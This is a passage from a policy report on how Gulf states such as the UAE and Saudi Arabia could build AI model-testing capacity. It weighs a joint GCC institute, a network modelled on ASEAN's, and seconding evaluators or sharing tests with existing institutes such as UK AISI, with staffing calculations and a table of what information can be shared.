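However, a developer whose model fails in one country could take it to another. Suppose each of six labs has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and that their mistakes are independent. A developer that tried all six would have a

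1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

chance of getting at least one certificate, which would then be valid in all six countries. A common register of failed tests would largely prevent this, if labs had to record a failure before the developer could withdraw its product.

The members might also apply the standard differently. In 2016 they agreed on a common value-added tax of 5%. The Middle East Institute reports that by June 2026 only four of the six had introduced it, at rates from 5% to 15%. Differences in testing would probably be harder to spot than differences in tax rates. For example, two labs could run the same cyber test and get different results because one gave the model a tenth as many tokens as the other.

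A network would make such differences easier to spot, because its members could repeat one another's tests. But it needs national teams to connect, and neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has an institute that could join. A single institute would avoid both problems, but would require a political agreement that is much harder to reach.

### What they would gain by pooling

The minimal national institute described earlier needs 11 people who are hard to find. If the UAE and Saudi Arabia each founded one, together they would need 22, and the other four GCC states would still have no institute.

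A larger team would also be less vulnerable to departures. If each cyber specialist has a 20% chance of leaving in a year, as in the earlier example, a team of three has about a 10% chance of losing at least two. If two such teams merged, the chance of losing at least four of the six would be under 2%. These figures assume that people leave for unrelated reasons, but a government that recalled its staff during a diplomatic quarrel could remove half the team in a day.

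Shared Arabic tests would save work too. A team could write questions in formal Arabic once and use them in all six countries, and many questions in Gulf dialects would work in several of them. The benefit-claim test would need more changes, because a claim that qualifies in Kuwait may not qualify in Bahrain. Countries could share the spoken phrases but write their own correct answers.

Such a test should use invented claimants, because they have no personal data to protect. *EU–Arab Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (Pericàs Riera, 2026) notes that several Arab countries have laws that keep data inside their borders and limit joint work on AI.

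The smaller states would probably gain the most. Bahrain and Kuwait are likely to run their public services on models built by others, and neither has an obvious reason to pay for a full institute of its own. With a share in a joint institute, they would not have to rely on developers for test results.

A joint institute might have more bargaining power with foreign developers because it would represent six customers. But it could also have more trouble getting access to the developers' unreleased models. Soliman (2025), in *From Crude to Compute*, a report for the Middle East Institute, notes that the United States judges safeguards and trust separately for each Gulf country. The UAE has a favoured export status that Saudi Arabia lacks. If staff from all six countries could use a model with its safeguards removed, Washington would probably judge the institute by the member country it trusted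 least.

### Would it be independent of the owners?

A shared institute seems to answer the objection that the state would be testing its own companies. Kuwait and Oman have much less at stake in G42 or Humain than the governments that own those companies, so Kuwaiti and Omani officials would have less reason to hide a bad result.

But the countries with the most at stake would probably also pay the most. *Saudi Arabia’s dispute with the UAE exposes a deeper regional power struggle* (Al Lawati, 2026) describes the two countries as the largest Arab economies. If together they provided three-quarters of the money, either country could cripple the institute by withholding its share.

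This problem is fairly easy to solve, because the institute would be cheap. At $9 million a year, each of the six countries would pay $1.5 million if they split the cost equally. If the UAE stopped paying, the other five could replace its share for an extra $300,000 each, which even Bahrain could afford.

The two countries' influence over staff and models would be harder to reduce. Most of the Gulf's experienced researchers work in Abu Dhabi or Saudi Arabia, and many of the institute's recruits would too. The institute would also depend on both governments for access to unreleased models. Riyadh might refuse to open Humain's records to a joint institute with Emirati staff, so a shared institute could lack the access that state ownership would give a national one.

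The rivalry between the two countries might make the tests tougher, since Emirati testers would have a strong incentive to find flaws in Saudi Arabia's ALLaM model, and Saudi testers to find them in the UAE's Falcon. But each government could dismiss the other's findings as hostile. The two could also agree to keep quiet about flaws in both models, which would be worse because nobody outside would know about them.

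The members could make such a deal harder by voting once on a rule that every result becomes public after 60 days, with dangerous details removed. If they voted on each report instead, the owner of a failed model would have a chance to block publication every time. The GCC's voting rules would determine how good that chance was.

### How the GCC makes decisions

The GCC's highest authority is the Supreme Council, made up of the six heads of state, with one vote per state. The Council can settle procedural matters by majority, but "substantive matters" require unanimous agreement among those taking part, and founding an institute would almost certainly count as substantive. The foreign ministers, who meet every quarter and prepare proposals for the leaders, follow the same voting rules.

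A GCC meeting is valid if two-thirds of the members attend, so in theory four states could found an institute while the other two stayed away. But an institute without the UAE and Saudi Arabia would have no authority over the region's main models, and it would lose much of its purpose if even one of them were missing.

If publication also needed unanimity, Saudi Arabia could block a report on ALLaM and the UAE could block one on Falcon. Each owner would then have the same veto it would have over a national institute. The institute would also have no standing GCC court to appeal to, since the GCC forms a separate commission for each dispute between members. The founding agreement would need to give publication decisions to the director or the board, under rules that a single state couldn't change.

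A dispute over location has already helped to derail one planned GCC institution, a joint central bank for a single currency. Oman withdrew from the project in 2006 over the timetable and the economic conditions for joining. The UAE left in 2009, after Riyadh was chosen over Abu Dhabi to host the bank, which the Middle East Institute says effectively derailed the project. The UAE may have had other reasons for leaving, since a central bank would have taken much more power from its members than an AI institute would. Still, Saudi Arabia and the UAE both want to be the region's centre for AI, so each would have reason to compete to host the institute.

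The GCC's plan for a joint civil aviation authority is a more hopeful precedent. Secretary-General Jasem Albudaiwi announced the plan on 3 December 2025, at a summit in Bahrain. According to AFM's *Gulf States Plan Single Aviation Regulator to Harmonise Airspace and Safety Standards* (2025), the authority would have its headquarters in the UAE and oversee more than 23 international airports and 17 national airlines. Governments own some of the Gulf's largest airlines, so the authority would supervise companies that belong to its own members.

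The case for the aviation authority is easier to make, however. A single flight can cross several Gulf states' airspace, and AFM reports that the plan should reduce delays. An AI institute could not offer ministers such a visible benefit. The aviation plan also dates from just before the worst Saudi-Emirati crisis in years. If the authority opens in the UAE with Saudi Arabia as a full member, that would be good evidence that joint regulation can survive such a crisis.

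The GCC could avoid another fight over the seat by putting the institute in a smaller state such as Bahrain or Kuwait. Recruitment would be harder because the institute would be further from MBZUAI and the big developers, though some staff could work from offices in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh.

### The UAE and Saudi Arabia in 2026

A decade ago Saudi Arabia and the UAE were close allies and fought together in Yemen. In December 2025, UAE-backed separatists advanced across southern Yemen and came close to the Saudi border. Saudi Arabia condemned the UAE's involvement and bombed a UAE-linked weapons shipment at the port of Mukalla. The UAE then announced it had withdrawn its forces from Yemen, but tensions remained, according to the Reuters report *UAE vice president visits Saudi Arabia in first visit since rift* (The Straits Times, 2026). Al Lawati reports that Riyadh also objects to Emirati policy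 in Sudan and the Horn of Africa.

The dispute seems to have spread to business. In May 2026 the UAE left OPEC, the oil exporters' group whose leading member is Saudi Arabia. In July, Emirati executives said that payments from Saudi Arabia had been delayed or returned since May, and news outlets reported that lorries carrying goods into the kingdom were sometimes waiting several days to enter. Mondaq's *The Reality Of UAE-Saudi Tensions* notes that neither government announced a change of policy. It argues that the two still agree on significant economic and foreign policy goals, and that the war with Iran has given both a reason to show unity.

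Relations showed signs of improving from the summer. On 21 July, senior media officials in both countries posted similar messages about their historical ties, both at 7 p.m. Riyadh time, as Azhari (2026) reported in *Saudi, UAE ministers use social media to signal unity*. On 29 September, the UAE's vice president, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, met Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman in Saudi Arabia, the first visit by a senior Emirati official since the rift. By October, the UAE was publicly supporting Saudi Arabia against attacks by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that holds Yemen's capital, but MEED's *Abu Dhabi mends fences with Riyadh* (2026) said that "strategic independence" remained a guiding principle for Emirati leaders.

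Relations are therefore better than they were in the spring, but a joint institute needs more trust than a state visit. Its staff would handle unreleased models and know about unfixed software flaws. A Saudi security official would have to accept that an Emirati colleague might take that knowledge back to the UAE.

In another such quarrel, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain cut diplomatic ties with Qatar in 2017 and closed their land, air and sea routes to it. The dispute lasted until January 2021. A joint institute founded in 2016 would have spent more than three years with three of its six members refusing to deal with Qatar. Frontier models change so quickly that the institute might never have recovered.

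The GCC works together best against external threats. In April 2026, after Iranian attacks on member states, its leaders met in Jeddah and called for faster progress on shared defences, including an early warning system for ballistic missiles. They also told the secretariat to speed up joint railway, electricity and pipeline projects, according to Khaleej Times' *GCC leaders say trust with Iran has eroded* (2026). Seven weeks later, officials were still reviewing studies and planning workshops, as WAM's *GCC Higher Committee reviews progress of joint projects* (2026) reported, though seven weeks is too short to judge a railway project.

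A shared body might therefore do best to start by testing foreign models. All six governments would want to know whether a new American or Chinese model could break into a Gulf power company, and they could find out without embarrassing another member. The institute could test Falcon and ALLaM later, once its staff had worked together for a few years. The risk is that it would never do so, and would avoid the tests that had made a shared body attractive.

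### What ASEAN has built

The closest regional comparison is the AI safety network that the leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) created by declaration in October 2025. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the network as voluntary and non-binding. Its tasks include sharing knowledge, coordinating research and helping members develop safeguards. The declaration left ministers to decide how the network would operate and who would fund it.

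In January 2026, ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia announced that Kuala Lumpur would host the secretariat, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). Malaysia had led the proposal and hosted the summit that adopted it. Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026) reported that the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said the network would strengthen cooperation on capacity-building, regulatory preparedness and safeguards. The progress reported by then was setting up the network and choosing its seat, with no shared test results.

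In November, Gobind told parliament that the government was now also developing a national body, the Malaysia AI Safety Institute, to research, test and assess AI risks and develop evaluation methods, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). Singapore already had an institute before the network existed. So Malaysia, which hosts the network, and Singapore, its technically strongest neighbour, both treat regional cooperation as an addition to national testing.

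ASEAN's experience suggests that a voluntary network is politically achievable. Countries can join without giving up control of their models, and a committed host can settle early where the network will be based. ASEAN's experience is much weaker evidence that such a network will produce good evaluations.

In 2025, researchers also proposed an AI safety institute for Africa, which would face almost the opposite difficulties from one in the Gulf. Few African governments own a large AI developer, so the institute would seldom have to judge a member's own model. But many have little money for testing, and the continent has well over a thousand languages. The GCC could easily pay for an institute and could do most of its language work in Arabic and English, but the institute would find it hardest to criticise models owned by the two members it needs most.

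### Building nationally, then connecting

Soliman recommends that Gulf countries build their own AI computing capacity quickly and connect it later. He argues that waiting for a perfect regional consensus could paralyse them, while never connecting would leave them as fragmented as Europe. He also recommends that each GCC country set up its own AI sandbox and "testing regime" for products nearing release.

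His advice is mainly about data centres and is less convincing for testing. A rich country can buy more chips, but six national testing teams would compete for the same few specialists. If each team were as large as the minimal institute, the six together would need 66 people in the hardest roles. His report was supported by the General Catalyst Institute, which is linked to an American venture capital firm. Investors in AI have more to gain from new data centres than from a slow, careful tester.

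The timing argument still applies to testing. Saudi Arabia will need testers before its national agent launches in February, and six governments are unlikely to agree on even a director by then.

Soliman's model for connecting later is the GCC Interconnection Authority, which links the members' power grids so that a country can draw electricity from its neighbours during a blackout. Each country keeps its own power stations. A network of testers could work similarly, with a Saudi team using an Emirati cyber range when its own was busy. But a model's test results can reveal its owner's weaknesses, while supplying electricity reveals very little about a country. The grid therefore shows that the six states can share equipment, but not that they would share unfavourable test results.

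The GCC could also develop a common standard through its secretariat. Three Bahraini members of parliament, Khaled Buanaq, Ahmed Al Salloom and Hisham Al Awadhi, have called for a unified Gulf AI strategy that would link education, regulation and joint planning. A parliamentary committee backed them, but the transport and telecommunications ministry warned that a GCC strategy could duplicate the Arab AI strategy that Arab ministers adopted in January 2025, according to The Daily Tribune's *GCC AI Strategy Proposal Heads to Parliament*. The ministry suggested a specialist working group under the GCC secretariat instead.

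According to the same article, much of this was already under way. A GCC working group on AI and emerging technologies held its sixth meeting in April 2025. Bahrain proposed a unified strategy there, a GCC committee later approved the idea, and Bahrain got the job of drafting it. The Supreme Council had separately asked its advisory body in December 2024 to prepare unified policies and laws on AI. The ministry's worry about duplication was reasonable, but testing would not have duplicated any of these efforts as the newspaper described them.

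Bahrain's draft could fill that gap without a new body. It could set a common format for test records, require labs to tell one another about failures, and commission one set of Arabic safety questions for all six countries. This would cost very little and wouldn't require Riyadh or Abu Dhabi to hand over a model. It would be most useful before the two build separate testing teams, because once each has its own methods, one will have to redo its tests to make the results comparable.

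## Borrowing staff and tests from existing institutes

The UAE and Saudi Arabia could also look for help outside the Gulf. An existing institute might lend them a few specialists, host some of their staff or run a test with them, and an independent evaluator might run tests for a fee. Any of these arrangements could start sooner than a GCC institute, because each would need one willing partner instead of five.

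### Four ways to borrow

The times in the table are rough estimates for a government that starts with no agreement in place.

| Arrangement | What the Gulf team gets | Who controls the result | Time to start | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign specialists seconded to a Gulf team | Daily work and teaching by experienced evaluators | The Gulf host, unless the agreement gives the lender a say | 6–12 months | Tests, code and the people the specialists trained |
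| Gulf staff placed in a foreign institute | Experience of how a working institute operates | The foreign institute | A year or more, mostly for vetting | The skills of those who come home |
| Joint testing exercise | A shared method and a check on the team's own results | Both sides, each for its own results | 3–6 months | A test that both can reuse |
| Paid independent evaluators | A finished evaluation | The customer, unless the contract guarantees publication | 1–3 months | A report, plus the test itself if the contract includes it |

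Secondment suits a team that can't yet tell whether a model got stuck because it is weak or because the test is bad. An experienced evaluator can work through these failures with local staff. The lending institute also continues to employ the evaluator, who will therefore still have a job if a Gulf official dislikes a finding and ends the posting.

A placement abroad would show Gulf staff all of an institute's work, including mistakes that are left out of its reports. But the five-year residence rule in AISI's security checks could keep newcomers off its most sensitive work. A trainee who did well might also take a job in London, so the Gulf employer would want trainees to promise to come back and work for it for a couple of years.

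Joint exercises need the least trust if both sides test a model that anyone can download. Suppose a Gulf team and Singapore's institute want to know how often an open-weight model answers dangerous requests in Gulf Arabic. They agree on the model version, the settings, 300 requests and what counts as a harmful answer. Then they run the test separately and exchange their records. The Gulf team finds harmful answers to 20% of requests, and Singapore finds them to 12%. The standard error of the difference is about

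√(0.20 × 0.80 / 300 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 300) ≈ 0.03

or three percentage points. A gap of eight points is therefore unlikely to be chance. Perhaps Singapore's scorers mistook some harmful answers in dialect for refusals, in which case the Gulf team has taught its more experienced partner something. The International Network has already agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

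Paying an evaluator is the quickest option but leaves the government with the least once the contract ends. Outside specialists will work with Gulf organisations, as the non-profits METR and SaferAI did when they advised G42 on its safety framework. A government that wanted more than a report could require the evaluator to hand over the code and let two local staff work on the test throughout. It should also give the evaluator the right to publish, or the arrangement will have the same weakness as any other private contract.

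### What institutes have promised one another

Governments have included staff exchanges in several agreements between institutes, usually in cautious language. In 2024, the British and American institutes planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and said they would look into exchanging staff, according to IT Pro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* (2024).

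Britain and Canada sounded more definite that year. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* promised measures to make secondments easier, and the two countries also planned to share computing resources. When they renewed the partnership in October 2026, they were "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities", according to the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). This suggests that few secondments, if any, had taken place by then.

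Australia is the closest precedent for a Gulf newcomer. When it signed a memorandum with Britain on 25 May 2026, its institute was still "being established", according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The two institutes agreed to share what they learn about AI capabilities and to study emerging risks. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* said the agreement would "open the door to staff exchanges", which does not commit either institute to send anyone.

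If Britain has moved this carefully with two of its closest allies, a Gulf state would do better to start by asking for one or two staff and a specific project.

### What a borrowed specialist could share

The main limit on borrowing staff and tests is that some of the information involved is too sensitive to share. A specialist on loan from AISI may know how to get round a model's safeguards, or what an unreleased model can do, and would not be allowed to use much of that knowledge in Abu Dhabi.

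*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to decide what information the institutes should share. It identifies three benefits of sharing. Agreement on standards spares companies from conflicting demands and gives them less reason to move to the most lenient country. Openness builds trust, and shared tools save other institutes from repeating work. The two main risks are that developers stop confiding in an institute that shares too much, and that a leak helps a criminal or a rival state.

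An institute would therefore check whether a useful piece of information includes a company's secrets, and whether leaking it could make AI systems more capable or increase national security risks. If the answer to both is clearly no, the information is a "No Brainer" and the institute shares it by default. If the answer to either is yes, it is "High Trust" information, which the institute keeps from the Network but might give to a particular ally. Anything less certain is a "Gray Area", which the institute decides case by case.

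The tiers, benefits and risks in the table below follow Thurnherr. The last column is a judgement about a specialist working in the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

| Information | Tier | Main benefit | Main risk | For a Gulf secondee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to run and expand an institute | No Brainer | Builds capacity | Low | Open |
| Standards for evaluation and risk management | No Brainer | Builds consensus | Low | Open |
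| Evaluation software | No Brainer | Lets others start testing sooner | Low | Open |
| Definitions of an AI incident | No Brainer | Makes international reporting easier | Low | Open |
| Unfinished safety research | Gray Area | Avoids duplicated work | May also help developers build stronger models | Open for Arabic and reliability, doubtful for cyber |
| Risk estimates and forecasts | Gray Area | Gives countries more foresight | May give attackers a reason to seek a model | Summaries only |
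| Results for released models | Gray Area | Builds a common view of the best models | May anger developers | Open for open-weight models, otherwise with the developer's consent |
| Detailed test methods | Gray Area | Lets more institutes run the tests | May show how to draw out dangerous abilities | Partly open for cyber, closed for biology |
| Results before release, and access to unreleased models | High Trust | Unlikely to outweigh the risk | Leaks to competitors and rival states | Closed |
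| Model weights and other company secrets | High Trust | Unlikely to outweigh the risk | Theft or copying | Closed |
| Reports of cyberattacks on developers | High Trust | Warns others what to prepare for | Reveals the developers' weaknesses | Closed |

The work in the open rows would keep a new team busy for a year or more. A secondee could help it build a test network with known, published software flaws, check whether open-weight models refuse dangerous requests in Arabic, and write the rules for reporting incidents. None of this requires AISI's secrets, but the team couldn't use the secondment to learn about the next American model before its release.

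Thurnherr's paper covers sharing among members of the Network. Neither Gulf state is a member, so a cautious lender might withhold even some Gray Area material. Sensitive reports are even harder to get, because Britain and Canada plan to exchange them partly through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

The paper also warns that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture". A Gulf team that copied every AISI method would copy AISI's blind spots too. Taking one of the secondees from another institute would reduce that danger a little.

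The framework assumes that an institute can decide for itself what to share. That has not been entirely true since September 2026, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. AISI said in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

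The US government relented in October, and AISI began testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was confident that access would continue, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

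Nationality could matter too. Earlier in the year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. An Emirati on placement in London might therefore need approval from the US government as well as AISI to test a new American model. British officials have just regained their own access and would be reluctant to risk it for a visitor.

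### Eight specialists for eighteen months

Suppose eight evaluators join a Gulf team for a year and a half. If AISI lent all eight, it would lose at most 8% of its technical staff, but the loss could be concentrated in one team. For illustration, if all eight came from a group of 30 cyber specialists, that group would lose more than a quarter of its members. The American centre, with perhaps 18 posts, would lose nearly half its staff if it lent all eight. Two people from each of four institutes would be easier to spare, but the Gulf government would have to negotiate four agreements.

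At the salaries NIST proposed for its specialists, with benefits, the eight would cost about $2.8 million in total before housing and travel. Time is the tighter limit:

8 people × 18 months = 144 person-months

If each specialist spends two months settling in and three handing over at the end, 104 person-months remain. If a third of that time goes to teaching, about 69 person-months are left for building and running tests.

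If a small cyber range takes 24 person-months, a set of Arabic safeguard tests takes 12, and the systems for running and recording tests take 12, the visiting specialists would have 21 left for evaluations. NIST's staffing plans imply up to about 60 person-months per published report. The specialists could therefore leave behind a working set of tests, but local staff would have to do much of the first full evaluation.

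For the work to continue, eight local people must be able to take over. Assume that trainees have 15 months with the specialists, that 20% leave each year, and that 80% of those who stay learn to work without supervision. The number of trainees needed, on average, is

8 / (0.8^1.25 × 0.8) ≈ 13

With 14 trainees, the chance of producing at least eight capable successors is only about 70%. Raising that chance above 90% would require 17 trainees, or about two per visitor, and each would get roughly two person-months of a specialist's teaching time.

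These trainees could be good engineers who have never evaluated a model, so they would be easier to find than the 11 specialists a minimal institute needs. A secondment gives the country eighteen months to train ordinary technical staff as evaluators, though it doesn't remove the shortage of specialists. The government would waste much of that time if it hired the trainees in month ten.

If a Gulf team needed a second group of eight visitors to repair the first group's cyber range, it would still lack the control over testing that Faisal Al Bannai called for. A useful check at month 15 would be for the local staff to run a complete evaluation while the visitors watch without answering questions.

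Staggering the visits would also help. If four specialists arrived at the start and four more came six months later, the second group would still be there when the local staff first ran the tests alone.

### Agreements that could carry a secondment

Both countries have agreements with Britain and the United States that might cover a loan of staff and tests, but the recent ones mostly concern chips, investment and general research.

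Only one of the US-UAE documents found names AI safety as a shared aim, and it is among the oldest. In September 2024 the two governments committed to "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and to negotiating a memorandum, according to the White House's *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Their principles also included "talent development and exchange", according to Middle East AI News' *UAE, US governments issue joint statement on artificial intelligence*. Such an exchange comes close to staff secondment, but it was the Biden administration that agreed to it.

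The Trump administration's agreement with the UAE, set out in the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, promises a one-gigawatt data centre, security standards and a joint working group, but does not mention model testing or staff exchanges. When officials met in March 2026, they agreed to "deepen technical exchanges" on export controls and investment screening, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Emirati officials could raise model testing and staff exchanges in the working group.

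Britain may be the easier partner for the UAE. In April 2026 the two countries agreed a framework for closer cooperation that covers AI, defence, trade and the energy transition, according to the UK government's *UK UAE joint statement April 2026* (2026). The framework doesn't list AI safety separately, so the UAE would have to ask for a testing project under the general heading of AI.

Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with the United States in November 2025. It covers chips, infrastructure and "building national capabilities", according to MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025). Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* also lists research and "human capacity building". Training evaluators would fit either phrase if the US government agreed to include it.

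Saudi Arabia's link with Britain has a practical advantage because it runs through AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The two countries announced a general research memorandum in March 2024 (UK government, *UK and Saudi Arabia unveil joint plan*, 2024), and the department is the British party to it, according to a later joint statement from the Saudi government. Ministers also discussed a closer AI partnership in February 2025 (MCIT, *Saudi Communications Minister Discusses Expanding AI Partnership with UK Secretary of State*, 2025). SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, has since told a UNESCO forum that countries "need to exchange tools and expertise", according to Arab News. Asking the British department for two evaluators would be an inexpensive way to act on that.

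Qatar has worked more closely with Britain than the UAE or Saudi Arabia has, at least in research. The UK-Qatar Joint AI Research Commission, led by Queen Mary University of London and Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha, began in 2024 with money from the UK government's Gulf Strategy Fund. It held three workshops in 2025 and then proposed a permanent research alliance. One of the alliance's four parts would deal with trust and governance, and the plan also includes talent programmes and work on Arabic AI.

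The commission has so far produced recommendations but no known model tests. Still, it shows that Britain will pay for AI cooperation with a Gulf state, and universities can exchange researchers without giving them access to AISI's restricted work. A similar arrangement between Queen Mary and MBZUAI or KAUST could cover the Arabic tests, though it would be less suitable for simulated cyberattacks.

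### Tools that need no permission

A Gulf team could start before anyone signs an agreement. Besides Inspect, UK AISI offers an Engineering Playbook for evaluators, released in July 2026. The International Network released its guide the same month. UK AISI says the guide complements NIST AI 800-2, the American guidance on automated evaluations, and includes common debugging tips.

Four engineers in Riyadh could use these to test an open-weight model on 300 Arabic requests this winter. They could use the Network's agreed principles as a checklist for the report. They should state the purpose of the test before designing it, give enough detail for others to repeat it, estimate the uncertainty, read some of the model's records to catch errors, and explain the main finding in plain language.

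Published tools don't include the secret questions that make a biology test hard to cheat on, and beginners can't rely on a manual to recognise when a surprising score looks wrong. The Network also hasn't yet settled how to test whole AI systems, the kind of testing Gulf ministries most need, although its next guidance is due to focus particularly on agents.

Still, a public report of this kind would help the team borrow staff later, because an institute deciding whether to send two people could see what the team had done and what it had got wrong.

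### Why a lender might refuse

AISI has many other potential partners. After AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries were extremely interested in learning from it. She named France, Germany and Canada as "middle powers" that Britain wanted to work with, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The UAE can pay the salaries of the people it borrows, but AISI would still have to find replacements in the same small pool, so an offer of expertise would be more persuasive than money. AISI might send two cyber specialists in exchange for two Arabic test designers, or for the chance to study anonymised records from the UAE's agent control tower.

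Politics could help or hinder a Gulf institute's efforts to borrow staff. Some people in Britain want closer AI ties with the Gulf for reasons that have little to do with testing. The Cambridge Middle East and North Africa Forum's *UK AI Diplomacy* (2025), written with a group that promotes the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, recommends exchange programmes and joint research, partly to expand British influence and counterbalance China. A government that shared those aims might lend staff readily but recall them just as readily after a quarrel over Yemen or Chinese technology. A Gulf team should therefore avoid tests that only visiting staff know how to run.

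The lending institute also risks its reputation. If two AISI employees worked on a Gulf report that cleared a Falcon model, officials in Abu Dhabi could say Britain backed the result, even if the two employees had disagreed with it. AISI would struggle to correct the record without revealing confidential work, and trying might damage relations between the two governments.

A written agreement could limit this risk. It could forbid the host from using the lender's name in publicity, and let the visiting staff publish a short dissent that leaves out dangerous details. It could also let the lender withdraw its staff if the host suppressed a finding. A sudden withdrawal would warn outsiders, but it would also leave the trainees without teachers. For a first project, the lender could reduce the risk by keeping its staff off state-owned models and having them help the Gulf team test foreign open-weight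 models and government AI agents instead.
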